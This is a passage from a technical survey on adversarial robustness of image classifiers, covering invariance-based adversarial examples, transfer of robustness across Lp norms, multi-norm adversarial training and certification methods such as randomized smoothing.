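If a small change can turn a 3 into a 5, a model can fail in a way that robust accuracy does not detect. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, distinguished two kinds of adversarial example. Let f(x) be the model's label for an image and O(x) the label that people would give it. For an altered image x′:

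- In a perturbation-based adversarial example, O(x′) = O(x) but f(x′) ≠ f(x). The picture still shows the same thing, and the model changes its answer.
- In an invariance-based adversarial example, O(x′) ≠ O(x) but f(x′) = f(x). The picture now shows something else, and the model keeps its old answer.

The follow-up paper *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) added the requirements that an invariance-based example lie inside the norm ball and that people still recognize some class in it. Without a size limit, the attack would be trivial, because an attacker could start from an 8 and submit any ordinary 3 that the model already misreads as an 8.

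The usual score counts a perturbation-based example as an error but an invariance-based example as correct, because in the second case the model's answer still matches the original label.

Jacobsen and colleagues illustrated the problem with a classifier that gives every input the same label. No change to any image can alter its output, so it has no perturbation-based adversarial examples. It is also useless, and an attacker can turn an image that it labels correctly into an image of any other class without changing the label it gives.

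Their second example is a classifier that tells which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier computes the point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. For a random point, those 10 account for only about 2% of the squared distance, so the classifier makes almost no mistakes on test data.

An attacker can exploit the ignored coordinates in two ways:

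1. Start on the outer sphere. Shrink the 490 coordinates that the classifier uses and enlarge the other 10, so that the point stays on the outer sphere. The classifier now measures a short distance and answers "inner". This is a perturbation-based example.
2. Start on the inner sphere. Leave the 490 coordinates alone and enlarge the other 10 until the point reaches the outer sphere. The classifier's measurement does not change, so it still answers "inner". This is an invariance-based example.

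Neither attack works from the other sphere. Someone who tested the classifier only with perturbation-based attacks would conclude that it is perfectly safe on the inner sphere.

### Editing digits inside the ball

A similar blind spot is easy to build for handwritten digits. Suppose a classifier first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. MNIST digits are nearly black and white already, so this step barely reduces accuracy, and it removes most changes smaller than 0.5. But an attacker can draw extra strokes on a 1 in a grey just below 0.5, so that people see a 4. The classifier erases the new strokes before classifying the digit.

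Jacobsen and colleagues wanted an attack that would work on real models, and designed one that does not consult the model. The L0 version works as follows:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and collect all training digits of other classes.
2. Rotate, shift, slant and resize those digits slightly, and pick the version closest to the 8. Here it is a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than 0.5, and group them into clusters.
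4. Apply different combinations of clusters to the 8, and use a generative model to pick the result that looks most like a real digit.

Often a single cluster of pixels is enough, such as the strokes that close the left side of an 8. The attack changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The L∞ version is simpler and moves each pixel towards the target digit by at most 0.3, the limit used in the MNIST challenge.

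Forty people then labelled a mix of unmodified and attacked digits. All of them agreed on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so the originals were not ambiguous.

The paper's introduction gives the attack's success rate as 55% for L0 and 21% for L∞, but its results section gives 48 and 14 out of 100. The results section counts a success when at least 70% of judges agree on a new label. For L0, the judges agreed on the original label for another 34 digits and reached no consensus on 18, which brings the total to 100. Tramèr and colleagues later reported 55 successes under the 70% rule but kept the 34 and the 18, which makes 107. The 48 and 14 probably follow the 70% rule, while the 55 and 21 count every digit for which the most common answer was a new label, since both papers use that looser rule when they test models. Under either rule, the L0 attack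 changed how judges labeled about half the digits, and the L∞ attack did so for between a seventh and a fifth.

The models mostly failed to detect the change. Mądry's digit classifier, trained for a budget of 0.3, kept the old label on every successful L∞ image, and the MNIST challenge would have scored those answers as correct. On the successful L0 images, the robust models' labels matched people's labels 27% to 58% of the time.

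It is less certain how much worse the robust models do than an undefended network. The undefended baseline on the L0 images was 54% in 2019 and 80% in 2020. Two of the five robust models did slightly better than the earlier figure, but all five did clearly worse than the later one. Tramèr and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, which is better evidence. They trained the same network with L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4, and the larger the budget, the less often it agreed with people on the edited digits. Even budgets below 0.1 left it more vulnerable to these edits than an undefended model.

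They also tested a certified model, whose designers had proved that it labels at least 87% of MNIST test digits correctly under every L∞ change of up to 0.4. On 100 digits attacked within that limit, the model matched the original labels 96% of the time but agreed with the human judges on only 63%. One of the researchers then edited 50 digits by hand within the same limit. People saw a new digit in 88% of them, and the model agreed with people on 12%, close to guessing. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even for images that people now see as a different digit.

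At 0.3, hand-editing changed the class of only 26% of digits, so the problem gets much worse between 0.3 and 0.4. Still, a model that perfectly meets the standard MNIST requirement would mislabel about a quarter of the digits after patient hand-editing.

Such models can still score well on ordinary tests because MNIST is tidy. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 as an example of a misleading cue. This number is presumably a poor guide to whether a drawing shows an 8, but within MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, and it withstands changes of up to 0.4. They also built a simple mathematical case with two main features. One equals +½ or −½ and determines the true label, and the other equals +1 or −1 and almost always matches that label in the training data. A classifier that uses only the second feature resists every change of up to 0.99, even though a change just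 above 0.5 to the first feature reverses the true label. Rotating and shifting digits during training made models agree with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

### Why a larger budget does not help

Enlarging the ball to include images like the rotated dog does not work, for the same reason it did not work for Gilmer and colleagues' altered backgrounds. Tramèr and colleagues give the general argument. For an image x, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different true label. If the norm does not match human judgement, some image x₁ lies further than ε* from x but still has the original label, while another image x₂ lies at distance ε* and has a new one.

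Every budget allows at least one of two errors. If the budget is below ε*, x₁ is outside the ball, and training does nothing to stop the model from mislabelling it. If the budget is ε* or more, x₂ is inside the ball, and a model that is perfectly robust throughout the ball must mislabel it.

An L∞ ball needs a radius of at least 0.87 to include the rotated dog, but a radius of 0.5 already lets an attacker turn any picture uniformly grey. An L2 ball needs a radius of 15.83 to include the dog, but participants in the Sharif study already mislabelled 43% of the specially designed images at a radius of 6. Some defences have nonetheless aimed for L∞ budgets of 32/255 on CIFAR-10, which are large enough that changes can turn one class into another.

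Setting a separate budget for each image, as Sharif and colleagues suggested, could keep x₂ out of every ball, but x₁ would stay outside too. A better distance measure could help with both. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compares images by a neural network's internal activations. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect measure would require solving the original problem. They call a distance aligned if every image with the same label as x is closer to x than any image with another label. Such a distance would give a perfect classifier, because one could keep one example of each class and give every new image the label of the nearest example.

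That standard is very demanding, because it requires every picture of a dog to be closer to a given dog picture than any picture of a cat is. A distance that only identified near-identical pictures would not meet it but could still be much better than L2. The proof rules out a perfect substitute for human labels but leaves room for a useful one. Removing the distance limit does not guarantee subtle changes either. In *SCOOTER* (2025), the 346 participants could tell that images from all six unrestricted attacks tested were altered.

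### What people see when the best models fail

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, that attacks within the 8/255 budget on CIFAR-10 can sometimes change what people see in an image, even though this budget is far smaller than any in the MNIST experiments. They trained what was then the most robust model at this budget, which scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, and asked people to label the 2,629 attacked images it got wrong.

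Three people and GPT-4 labelled every image. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, and in the rest no class was clearly visible.

On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 images correctly. Assuming they would have labelled all the other test images correctly, their accuracy over the full set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately predicted that models will level off at about 90%, based on how robustness improves with more data and computing power.

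The match is suggestive, but the two figures measure different things. The attack targeted the network, so 90.46% does not measure how well people would withstand an attack aimed at them. All three people were members of the research team. The images were difficult even before the attack, when the same people mislabelled more than one in ten of them.

Most of the model's failures are still real, because 1,902 of the 2,629 images still showed their original class. Removing the invalid images raises the model's score only from 73.71% to 79.49%. Part of the remaining shortfall on the leaderboard is therefore probably due to the budget, but most of it is due to the models.

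Earlier researchers had seen little sign of this at small budgets, probably because they attacked weaker models. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that small changes designed against ordinary networks hardly affected what people saw, while equally small changes designed against adversarially trained networks often made people see a different class. A plausible reason is that a robust network no longer relies on faint patterns that people overlook, so an attacker has to alter features that people use too. If so, invalid images will become more common as defences improve.

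In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) altered two images, within 8/255, until a defence he had helped to design labelled a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. When he showed the images to a lecture audience with a short list of possible labels, most people gave the same answers as the model. The images show that this can happen, but two examples chosen by a designer of the defence are weak evidence of how often it does.

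Fort argues that benchmarks should not count such cases as failures. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing from the test set any image that an attack can make invalid, as judged by people. But their list of 727 images comes from attacks on a single model. Attacks on a different model would produce different images, and people would have to label those too.

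## Does protection in one norm carry over to another?

In the MNIST challenge, attackers could not change any pixel of a digit by more than 0.3, and Mądry and colleagues' network held up well under that rule for years. Sharma and Chen dropped the rule in 2017, the year the challenge opened, in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*. Their attack keeps the L1 norm of the change small but lets single pixels change by any amount, and it fooled the same network almost every time.

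### The MNIST network outside its ball

Their attack, the elastic-net attack or EAD, looks for an altered digit x′ that minimizes

c · g(x′, t) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

The term g falls as a network moves towards the attacker's chosen wrong label t, and stops falling once that label leads by a set margin. The L1 term favours large changes to a few pixels. Sharma and Chen trained three undefended networks of the same design, altered digits to fool those, and then tested the altered digits on the defended network. They did not use the defended network's gradients. In the most successful setting, the defended network gave the attacker's chosen label to 98.5% of a sample of 1,000 altered digits. The best L∞ attack they tried in the same way reached 75.1%.

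At that setting, the largest change to any pixel averaged 1, the whole range from black to white. Sharma and Chen argued that the altered digits still showed little visible distortion, so L∞ alone is a poor measure of what people see. Their evidence is weaker than it looks from the 98.5% success rate, because the digits they printed came from a gentler setting, at which only 27.4% of targeted attacks worked. At the 98.5% setting, the average L1 size of the change was 93, and the brightness values of an average MNIST digit add up to only about 102. A change that large could erase most of one digit or draw most of another. Nobody asked people to label the results, so a person may also read some of the successes as the target digit.

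Sharma and Chen also tried to improve the defense by training with a larger L∞ budget. Their retrained network scored 91% under attack with a budget of 0.3, but with 0.4 it scored 11.35% even on clean digits, exactly what a network gets by answering "1" every time. Other researchers later trained networks successfully at 0.4, so the collapse was caused by that training procedure, not by a hard limit.

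Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, measured the same network more thoroughly. They ran many attacks in each norm and kept the smallest change that any attack found for each digit image. The table gives the median of those changes and the accuracy at a fixed budget.

| | Ordinary network | Mądry's network |
|---|---|---|
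| L∞: median change needed | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| L∞: accuracy at 0.3 | 0% | 88% |
| L2: median change needed | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| L2: accuracy at 1.5 | 8% | 35% |
| L0: median change needed | 9 pixels | 4 pixels |
| L0: accuracy at 12 pixels | 19% | 0% |

Adversarial training made the network about four times harder to fool in L∞, slightly harder in L2, and easier in L0. The L0 failures are harder to dismiss than Sharma and Chen's, because changing four pixels will rarely alter which digit people read. Sharif and colleagues needed about 35 pixels to turn one digit into another by hand.

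The L2 figure depended heavily on the attack. The strongest direct gradient attack gave a median of 4.8, and Mądry and colleagues had reported more than 5. The Boundary Attack gave a median of 1.4. It uses only the network's labels. It starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong.

Schott and colleagues built a rival design called analysis by synthesis, which learns a separate generative model for each digit and picks the one that best explains the image. Fooling it took a median L2 change of 2.3 or a median of 22 changed pixels, both much more than Mądry's network required, but its accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.3 was only 8%. A variant that first turns every pixel black or white did very well in L∞ and L0, but its median L2 change fell to 1.3. Neither version was strong in all three norms. The L∞ ranking also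 depended on the budget. At 0.3 Mądry's network beat the black-and-white variant by 88% to 77%, but at 0.35 the variant would have won easily, because the median change needed to fool Mądry's network is only 0.34.

### Filters that ignore small changes

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found out why the network behaves this way by looking at its first layer. Nearly all the filters there have tiny weights. Three have a single large weight, and each of those computes either ReLU(α(x − 0.3)) or ReLU(α(x − 0.7)) for a pixel value x, where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For one of the three, α is 1.34 and the threshold is 0.3. Its response to a black background pixel is:

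| Attacker raises the pixel from 0 to | Filter's output | Slope of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 1.34 |

Most pixels of an MNIST digit are black background. An L∞ attacker can raise them all to just under 0.3 and the filter still outputs nothing, so the attack can't reach the rest of the network through it. The threshold doesn't protect against an L1 or L2 attacker, who can leave most pixels unchanged and activate the filter by raising a few to 0.8.

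It does hide the weakness, though. The slope is zero at a black pixel, so an attacker can't use the gradient to find which pixels are worth raising, and PGD stalls even though a successful change exists nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking, and Tramèr and Boneh measured its effect on their own L∞-trained network. With an L2 budget of 2, PGD left the network at 78.1% accuracy, and the Boundary Attack left it at 14.0%. With an L1 budget of 10, a gradient attack left it at 66.9%, and the Pointwise Attack left it at 15.0%. The Pointwise Attack adds random black and white dots until the label changes, then removes as many as it can. When they took the best attack for each digit, accuracy was 12.1% in L1 and 11.3% in L2. An undefended network scored 12.4% and 8.5%, so L∞ training had given practically no protection in the other two norms.

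Masking is probably also why Sharma and Chen's attack worked so well. They took their gradients from undefended networks, which had no threshold to interfere with them.

Schott and colleagues first described Mądry's network as overfitted to L∞. The published abstract of *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* drops that word and states that the network is less robust to L0 perturbations than undefended networks. Tramèr and Boneh thought the overfitting criticism somewhat unfair, because the network does what its designers trained it to do. That seems right, since L∞ training covers only changes inside the L∞ ball.

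### Uneven transfer on photographs

The threshold trick depends on pixels that are nearly all black or white, so MNIST could be a special case. Photographs have many pixel values in between, and for them protection in one norm carries over to another only partially and unevenly.

*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, by Croce and Hein, reports the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained only against L∞ changes of 8/255. The network scored 48.1% under L∞ attack and 59.8% under L2 attack with a budget of 0.5, but 7.7% under L1 attack with a budget of 12. Araujo and colleagues used a larger L2 budget of about 0.8. At that budget, their L∞-trained network scored 37% under L2 attack, compared with 52% for a network trained on L2 attacks. The gap was smaller under L∞ attack, where the L2-trained network scored 37% and the L∞-trained one scored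 43%.

Networks trained against L∞ attacks are usually weakest against L1 attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard and found that accuracy in each model's worst norm was on average 23.5 percentage points below its L∞ accuracy. Training on L1 attacks can appear to transfer better. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiments, an L1-trained network had 53.4% accuracy against L∞ changes of 4/255, while an L∞-trained network had 16.4% accuracy against L1 attacks. But at 8/255, twice that L∞ budget, Croce and Hein found little transfer in either direction. Provable guarantees can also fail to carry over. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019), two MNIST networks that combined provable training in one norm with adversarial training in another still had no guarantee in at least one norm.

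Araujo and colleagues also found that L∞ training raised the largest single-value change in an L2 PGD attack from 0.075 to 0.200, while the L2 size stayed the same. They then used an attack that looks for the smallest successful L2 change instead of using all of a fixed budget. On the ordinary network, most of the resulting adversarial images lay inside both the L∞ and L2 balls. After L∞ training, most lay outside the L∞ ball but were no further from the original in L2. The training had moved the errors out of the L∞ ball and into the part of the L2 ball outside it.

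Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do L1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, found something similar for L1. They kept the L1 budget fixed, added a cap on the change to any single value, and enforced both limits during the attack's search. For 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained network, they looked for the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its success. This cap was never above 32/255. In six of the 12 CIFAR settings it was 8/255 or less, so the attack could keep nearly all of its success inside the standard L∞ ball. The cap varied much more for adversarially trained networks.

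L1 and L∞ attacks on an undefended network often exploit errors that either attacker could reach. Much of the separation between these classes of attack appears only after someone has trained a defence against one of them.

### A problem in which two norms conflict

If a network fails in a norm it wasn't trained on, training it in that norm too might fix the failure, but Tramèr and Boneh constructed a problem for which this cannot work.

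Suppose each input has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, and the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 0.02 times the label. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the sum of all of them predicts it well, because the sum has a mean of 200 or −200 and a standard deviation of only √10,000 = 100.

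Suppose an input has one strong feature equal to 1 and 10,000 weak features that sum to 200. One classifier uses only the sign of the strong feature, and another uses the sign of the weak features' sum. An L∞ attacker who may change every feature by up to 0.04 can lower the strong feature only to 0.96, which doesn't change the first classifier's output. But the same attacker can lower the sum by 10,000 × 0.04 = 400, to −200, which flips the second classifier's output. An L1 attacker whose changes may total 2 across all features can flip the first classifier's output by moving the strong feature from 1 to −1, but can lower the sum of the weak features only to 198.

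| Classifier | No attack | L∞ change of 0.04 | L1 change of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

A cleverer classifier might combine the two kinds of feature and resist both attacks. The theorem rules this out, and the proof is short.

1. Take an input with label +1 and let the L∞ attacker subtract 0.04 from every weak feature. The strong feature still points to +1 (95% of the time), and the weak features now look exactly like those of a −1 input.
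2. Take an input with label −1 and let the L1 attacker flip the strong feature. It now points to +1 (95% of the time), and the weak features look like those of a −1 input, because that is what they are.
3. The attacked inputs in steps 1 and 2 have the same distribution but different labels. Let p be the share of them that a classifier labels +1. It is right on a share p of the inputs from step 1 and a share 1 − p of those from step 2.
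4. Do the same for the opposite mixture, in which the strong feature points to −1 and the weak ones to +1. Let q be the share that the classifier labels +1. These labels are right after an L1 attack and wrong after an L∞ attack.

Averaging over the two labels gives

accuracy under the L∞ attack = ½(p + 1 − q)

accuracy under the L1 attack = ½(q + 1 − p)

A classifier's accuracies under the L∞ and L1 attacks always add up to 1. For example, a classifier with p = 0.8 and q = 0.3 scores 75% under the L∞ attack and 25% under the L1 attack. Every classifier therefore has an average error of at least 1/2 over the two attacks, which is no better than giving every input the same label. An attacker who can choose the stronger attack for each input does at least as well as this average, so the bound also holds for the union of the two perturbation types. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive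 perturbations.

The theorem covers a distribution that Tramèr and Boneh describe as much simpler than real data, so it does not prove that protection in L1 conflicts with protection in L∞ on photographs. They treat the conflict as a hint about the superficial patterns that networks learn. It is not inevitable on photographs, because people can usually label one after either a faint change to every pixel or a large change to a few. Photographs must therefore contain features that survive both.

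Whether the two norms conflict also depends on the budgets. If the L1 budget in the example falls from 2 to 0.9, the attacker can no longer push the strong feature past zero, and the classifier that reads only that feature scores 95% under both attacks. If instead the L∞ budget falls from 0.04 to 0.01, the sum of the weak features still has a mean of 100 under attack, one standard deviation above zero. The classifier that uses this sum then scores 84% under the L∞ attack and 97.6% under the L1 attack.

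### The same conflict with shifts and rotations

Tramèr and Boneh proved a nearly identical result for L∞ changes paired with small shifts and rotations. They arrange the features in a grid, like pixels in an image, and let the strong feature vary, with a mean equal to the label and a standard deviation of 0.5. A shift moves the strong feature to another position, so an attacker who can shift the image by up to three pixels in each direction can move it to any of 7 × 7 = 49 positions.

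A classifier that reads the strong feature at its usual position will then read a weak feature instead. It cannot easily locate the strong one, because a value near 1 does not stand out among 48 others that vary with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier can avoid this problem by ignoring all 49 positions and summing the weak features elsewhere, but an L∞ attacker defeats that sum as before.

The bound here is slightly weaker. The average error is at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of positions. For N = 49, at least 200 weak features and the same ratio of strong to weak as above, Tramèr and Boneh estimated the bound numerically at about 0.425. A separate classifier for each attack can keep the error against that attack below 10%.

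### Training on several types at once

Tramèr and Boneh tested real networks by extending adversarial training to several perturbation types in two ways. Both strategies attack each training image with every type. The "max" strategy then trains on the version with the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on all the versions. They scored the networks on the union of perturbation types, counting an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every type.

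A network cannot score higher on the union than it does on its worst single type. Tramèr and Boneh therefore trained a separate network for each type and took the lowest score as the ceiling for a single network. The table compares this ceiling with the accuracy of a network trained with the "max" strategy. The last column gives the same network's accuracy when the attacker may blend the types.

| Data and perturbation types | Ceiling | Union | Blended |
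|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: L∞ 0.3, L1 10, L2 2 | 71.8% | 52.4% | not tested |
| MNIST: L∞ 0.3, rotations and shifts | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10: L∞ 4/255, L1 7.8 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10: L∞ 4/255, rotations and shifts | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |

The worst result is for three norms on MNIST, the easiest dataset, and gradient masking is partly responsible. The network trained on all three norms learned the same threshold filters as Mądry's. These filters lowered its training loss in every norm by masking the gradients that the training attacks relied on, but the network was less robust to L1 and L2 attacks than it appeared. Networks trained on L1 or L2 attacks alone became robust without the filters, even though the filters would have given them a lower training loss. The 20-point shortfall is therefore due more to a failure of gradient-based training than to a conflict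 between norms.

On CIFAR-10 the shortfall is about five points for both pairs. Networks trained with either strategy reached 100% accuracy on the attacked training images, so the shortfall appears only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorized the training images because they could not find features that resist both attacks, but a shortage of data would produce much the same result.

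The network also classified most images correctly under either all of the attacks or none of them. For L∞ with L1, the average of the two single-type scores was 64.1%, only three points above the union score. If the trade-off between the two norms had been as severe as in the theorem, the network would have misclassified many images under one attack but not the other.

### Attackers who blend

An attacker can combine types of perturbation in one image. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker split the budget between two types, for example by using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed L∞ noise.

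Blending attacks from two norms should gain an attacker little over using the stronger one alone. A linear classifier adds up the effects of all changes, so if the full L∞ budget can shift its score by at most 3 and the full L1 budget by at most 5, a blend that uses half of each can shift it by at most 4. A linear classifier that resists both pure attacks therefore resists every blend. Networks are close to linear near an image, and the CIFAR-10 network lost only about three points to blends of L∞ and L1. This reasoning can fail for non-linear classifiers. Tramèr and Boneh also constructed a case in which a non-linear classifier scores at least 65% against the union of L∞ and L1, but no classifier beats 50% against blends.

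Rotations are different because they turn the image rather than add something to it. In the grid example, a small shift may already harm a given input as much as any larger shift could. An attacker who can blend perturbation types can then use the rest of the shift budget for noise, which an attacker limited to pure types cannot do. Accuracy fell correspondingly further, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

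A defence built from a list of attack classes can fail against an attack that combines them. The MNIST network was trained on both types and resisted each on more than 83% of digits, but an attacker who combined the two beat it on more than a third. Nothing suggests that real attackers would limit themselves to one class.

### Training for unions since 2019

Later researchers mostly settled on testing CIFAR-10 models against the union of L∞ at 8/255, L2 at 0.5 and L1 at 12. They also proposed several alternatives to Tramèr and Boneh's two strategies.

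- MSD computes a step for each of the three norms at every stage of the attack and takes whichever raises the loss most.
- SAT picks one norm at random for each batch of images, which makes training about as cheap as for a single norm.
- E-AT, by Croce and Hein, alternates between L1 and L∞ and skips L2.
- RAMP, which Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, introduced, takes images that the network still gets right under one attack and trains it to give similar outputs under another. It also mixes in updates from ordinary training wherever they point the same way as the adversarial ones.

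Croce and Hein justified skipping L2 with the same linear argument that applies to blends. A linear classifier that resists attacks in both the L1 and L∞ balls also resists all blends of the two. The set of blends contains an L2 ball of radius about 0.61, which is more than the 0.5 required, whereas the union of the L1 and L∞ balls contains one of radius only about 0.22. The argument is only a rule of thumb for networks, which are not linear.

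Jiang and Singh compared all the methods on one network design, ResNet-18, trained from scratch.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AVG (Tramèr and Boneh) | 84.6% | 40.1% |
| MAX (Tramèr and Boneh) | 80.4% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 43.9% |
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.4% |
| E-AT | 82.2% | 42.4% |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 44.6% |

The 2024 method beats the 2019 one by 0.6 points, which is about the spread between repeated runs. A network of this size trained on L∞ alone scores about 48%, so adding the other two norms lowers the score by three or four points, a loss that hardly changed between 2019 and 2024.

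Training time fell much further. MAX takes nearly three times as long as training against one norm, while E-AT takes about as long as training against one. E-AT can also be used to fine-tune an existing network. Croce and Hein took the L∞-trained network that scored 7.7% in L1, fine-tuned it for three passes through the training images, and raised its union accuracy from 7.7% to 42.2%. Its L∞ accuracy fell from 48.1% to 44.3%. Three passes should not have been enough if the features needed for L1 were wholly different from those needed for L∞. Fine-tuning has since become the common approach, according to *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), because networks trained from scratch on many attacks still perform poorly.

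Larger networks and extra data helped more than new methods. Jiang and Singh reached a union accuracy of 53.3% on CIFAR-10 by fine-tuning a large L∞-trained network, and their best on ImageNet was 29.1%. The most robust L∞ model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard now scores 75.28% in that norm alone, but this comparison overstates the advantage of single-norm training, because far more effort and computing power has gone into it.

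Progress since then has been gradual. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty on the network's weights to RAMP and reports the best union accuracy yet at two sets of budgets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several networks and chooses among them for each image. It reached 18.23% on CIFAR-100, against 15.21% for MSD and 15.86% for ERMC, a method from *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024). On ImageNet-100, a subset with a hundred classes, it reached 39.65%, against 35.84% for MSD and 37.52% for ERMC.

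Some reported union scores are not comparable with these. *Generalist++* (2025) lists a ResNet-18 with 46.24% accuracy in L∞, 65.09% in L2 and 55.67% in a column headed "Union". That last number is the average of the other two, but a true union score cannot be higher than the lower of the two, 46.24%.

How far a union score falls below the worst single-norm score depends on whether the same images fail in each norm. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024), which extends certificates to unions of norms, describes the two extremes. If every image that fails in one norm also fails in the other, the union score equals the worst single-norm score. If no image fails in both, the errors add up, so 50% error in each of two norms could mean a union accuracy of zero. Real networks are very close to the first extreme. The ResNet-18 trained with RAMP, for example, scored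 46.0% in its worst norm and 44.6% on the union.

Which norm is hardest to defend against depends on the budgets. When Jiang and Singh raised the L2 budget from 0.5 to 1.5, L2 went from the easiest of the three norms to the hardest, and union accuracy fell to 37.1%, close to the 37.2% accuracy under L2 alone. When they instead lowered the L∞ budget to 2/255, L1 became the hardest, and union accuracy rose to 59.1%, the same as the accuracy under L1 alone. At that setting the L∞ ball lies entirely inside the L2 ball, so the union of all three balls is just the union of the L1 and L2 balls.

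## What does a robustness certificate promise?

All the union scores above come from attacks, so a better attack could lower any of them. Certificates do not have this weakness because they prove that a label holds throughout a stated region. For image classifiers, the region is nearly always a norm ball around one image.

A robustness certificate proves that a label is stable, not that it is correct. If a model mistakes a photograph of a dog for a cat, it can still have a valid certificate that every image within an L2 distance of 1 also gets the label "cat". Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that certifying correctness would require the true label when the model is used, and that no current method comes close to doing this. On a test set the true labels are available, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of images that a model labels correctly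 and with a certificate of at least a given radius.

Checking a whole ball exactly is too slow for large networks, and in 2019 no exact method worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Practical methods are therefore conservative, meaning that they may fail to certify an image that is safe. Most research concerns three of these methods.

### Voting under noise

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new one, g. To label an image, g makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, runs f on each copy and takes the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g's label cannot change within an L2 radius of

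R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here p_A is the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. Researchers assume the worst case, p_B = 1 − p_A, which reduces the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 1.16.

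The proof for two classes goes as follows:

1. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
2. All that is known about f is that it gives the winning label to 99% of the original cloud. The proof therefore looks for the worst classifier that fits this fact.
3. The worst one has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, 2.33 standard deviations from the image, with 1% of the cloud beyond it.
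4. A move of 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16, puts the centre of the cloud on that boundary and ties the vote. After any shorter move, the original label still wins.

Gaussian noise spreads equally in every direction, so only the straight-line length of δ matters. Cohen and colleagues also proved that, for any change longer than R, some classifier with the same vote would switch labels. The guaranteed region is therefore exactly an L2 ball. The norm comes from the shape of the noise, not from assumptions about what attackers do.

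Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to estimate a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is only about 0.99993, so the radius can never exceed about 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. On 500 such images, their best classifier for each radius scored:

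| L2 radius | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

An L2 change of 1.0 can move one value from black to white, or a thousand values by 8 brightness steps each. Larger radii need more noise, which destroys more of the picture and lowers clean accuracy.

### Tracking intervals through the network

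Interval bound propagation works in L∞, where an attacker may change each input value by up to ε, so each value lies in an interval of width 2ε. The method carries these intervals through the network layer by layer and issues a certificate if no combination of final scores within the resulting intervals could change the label.

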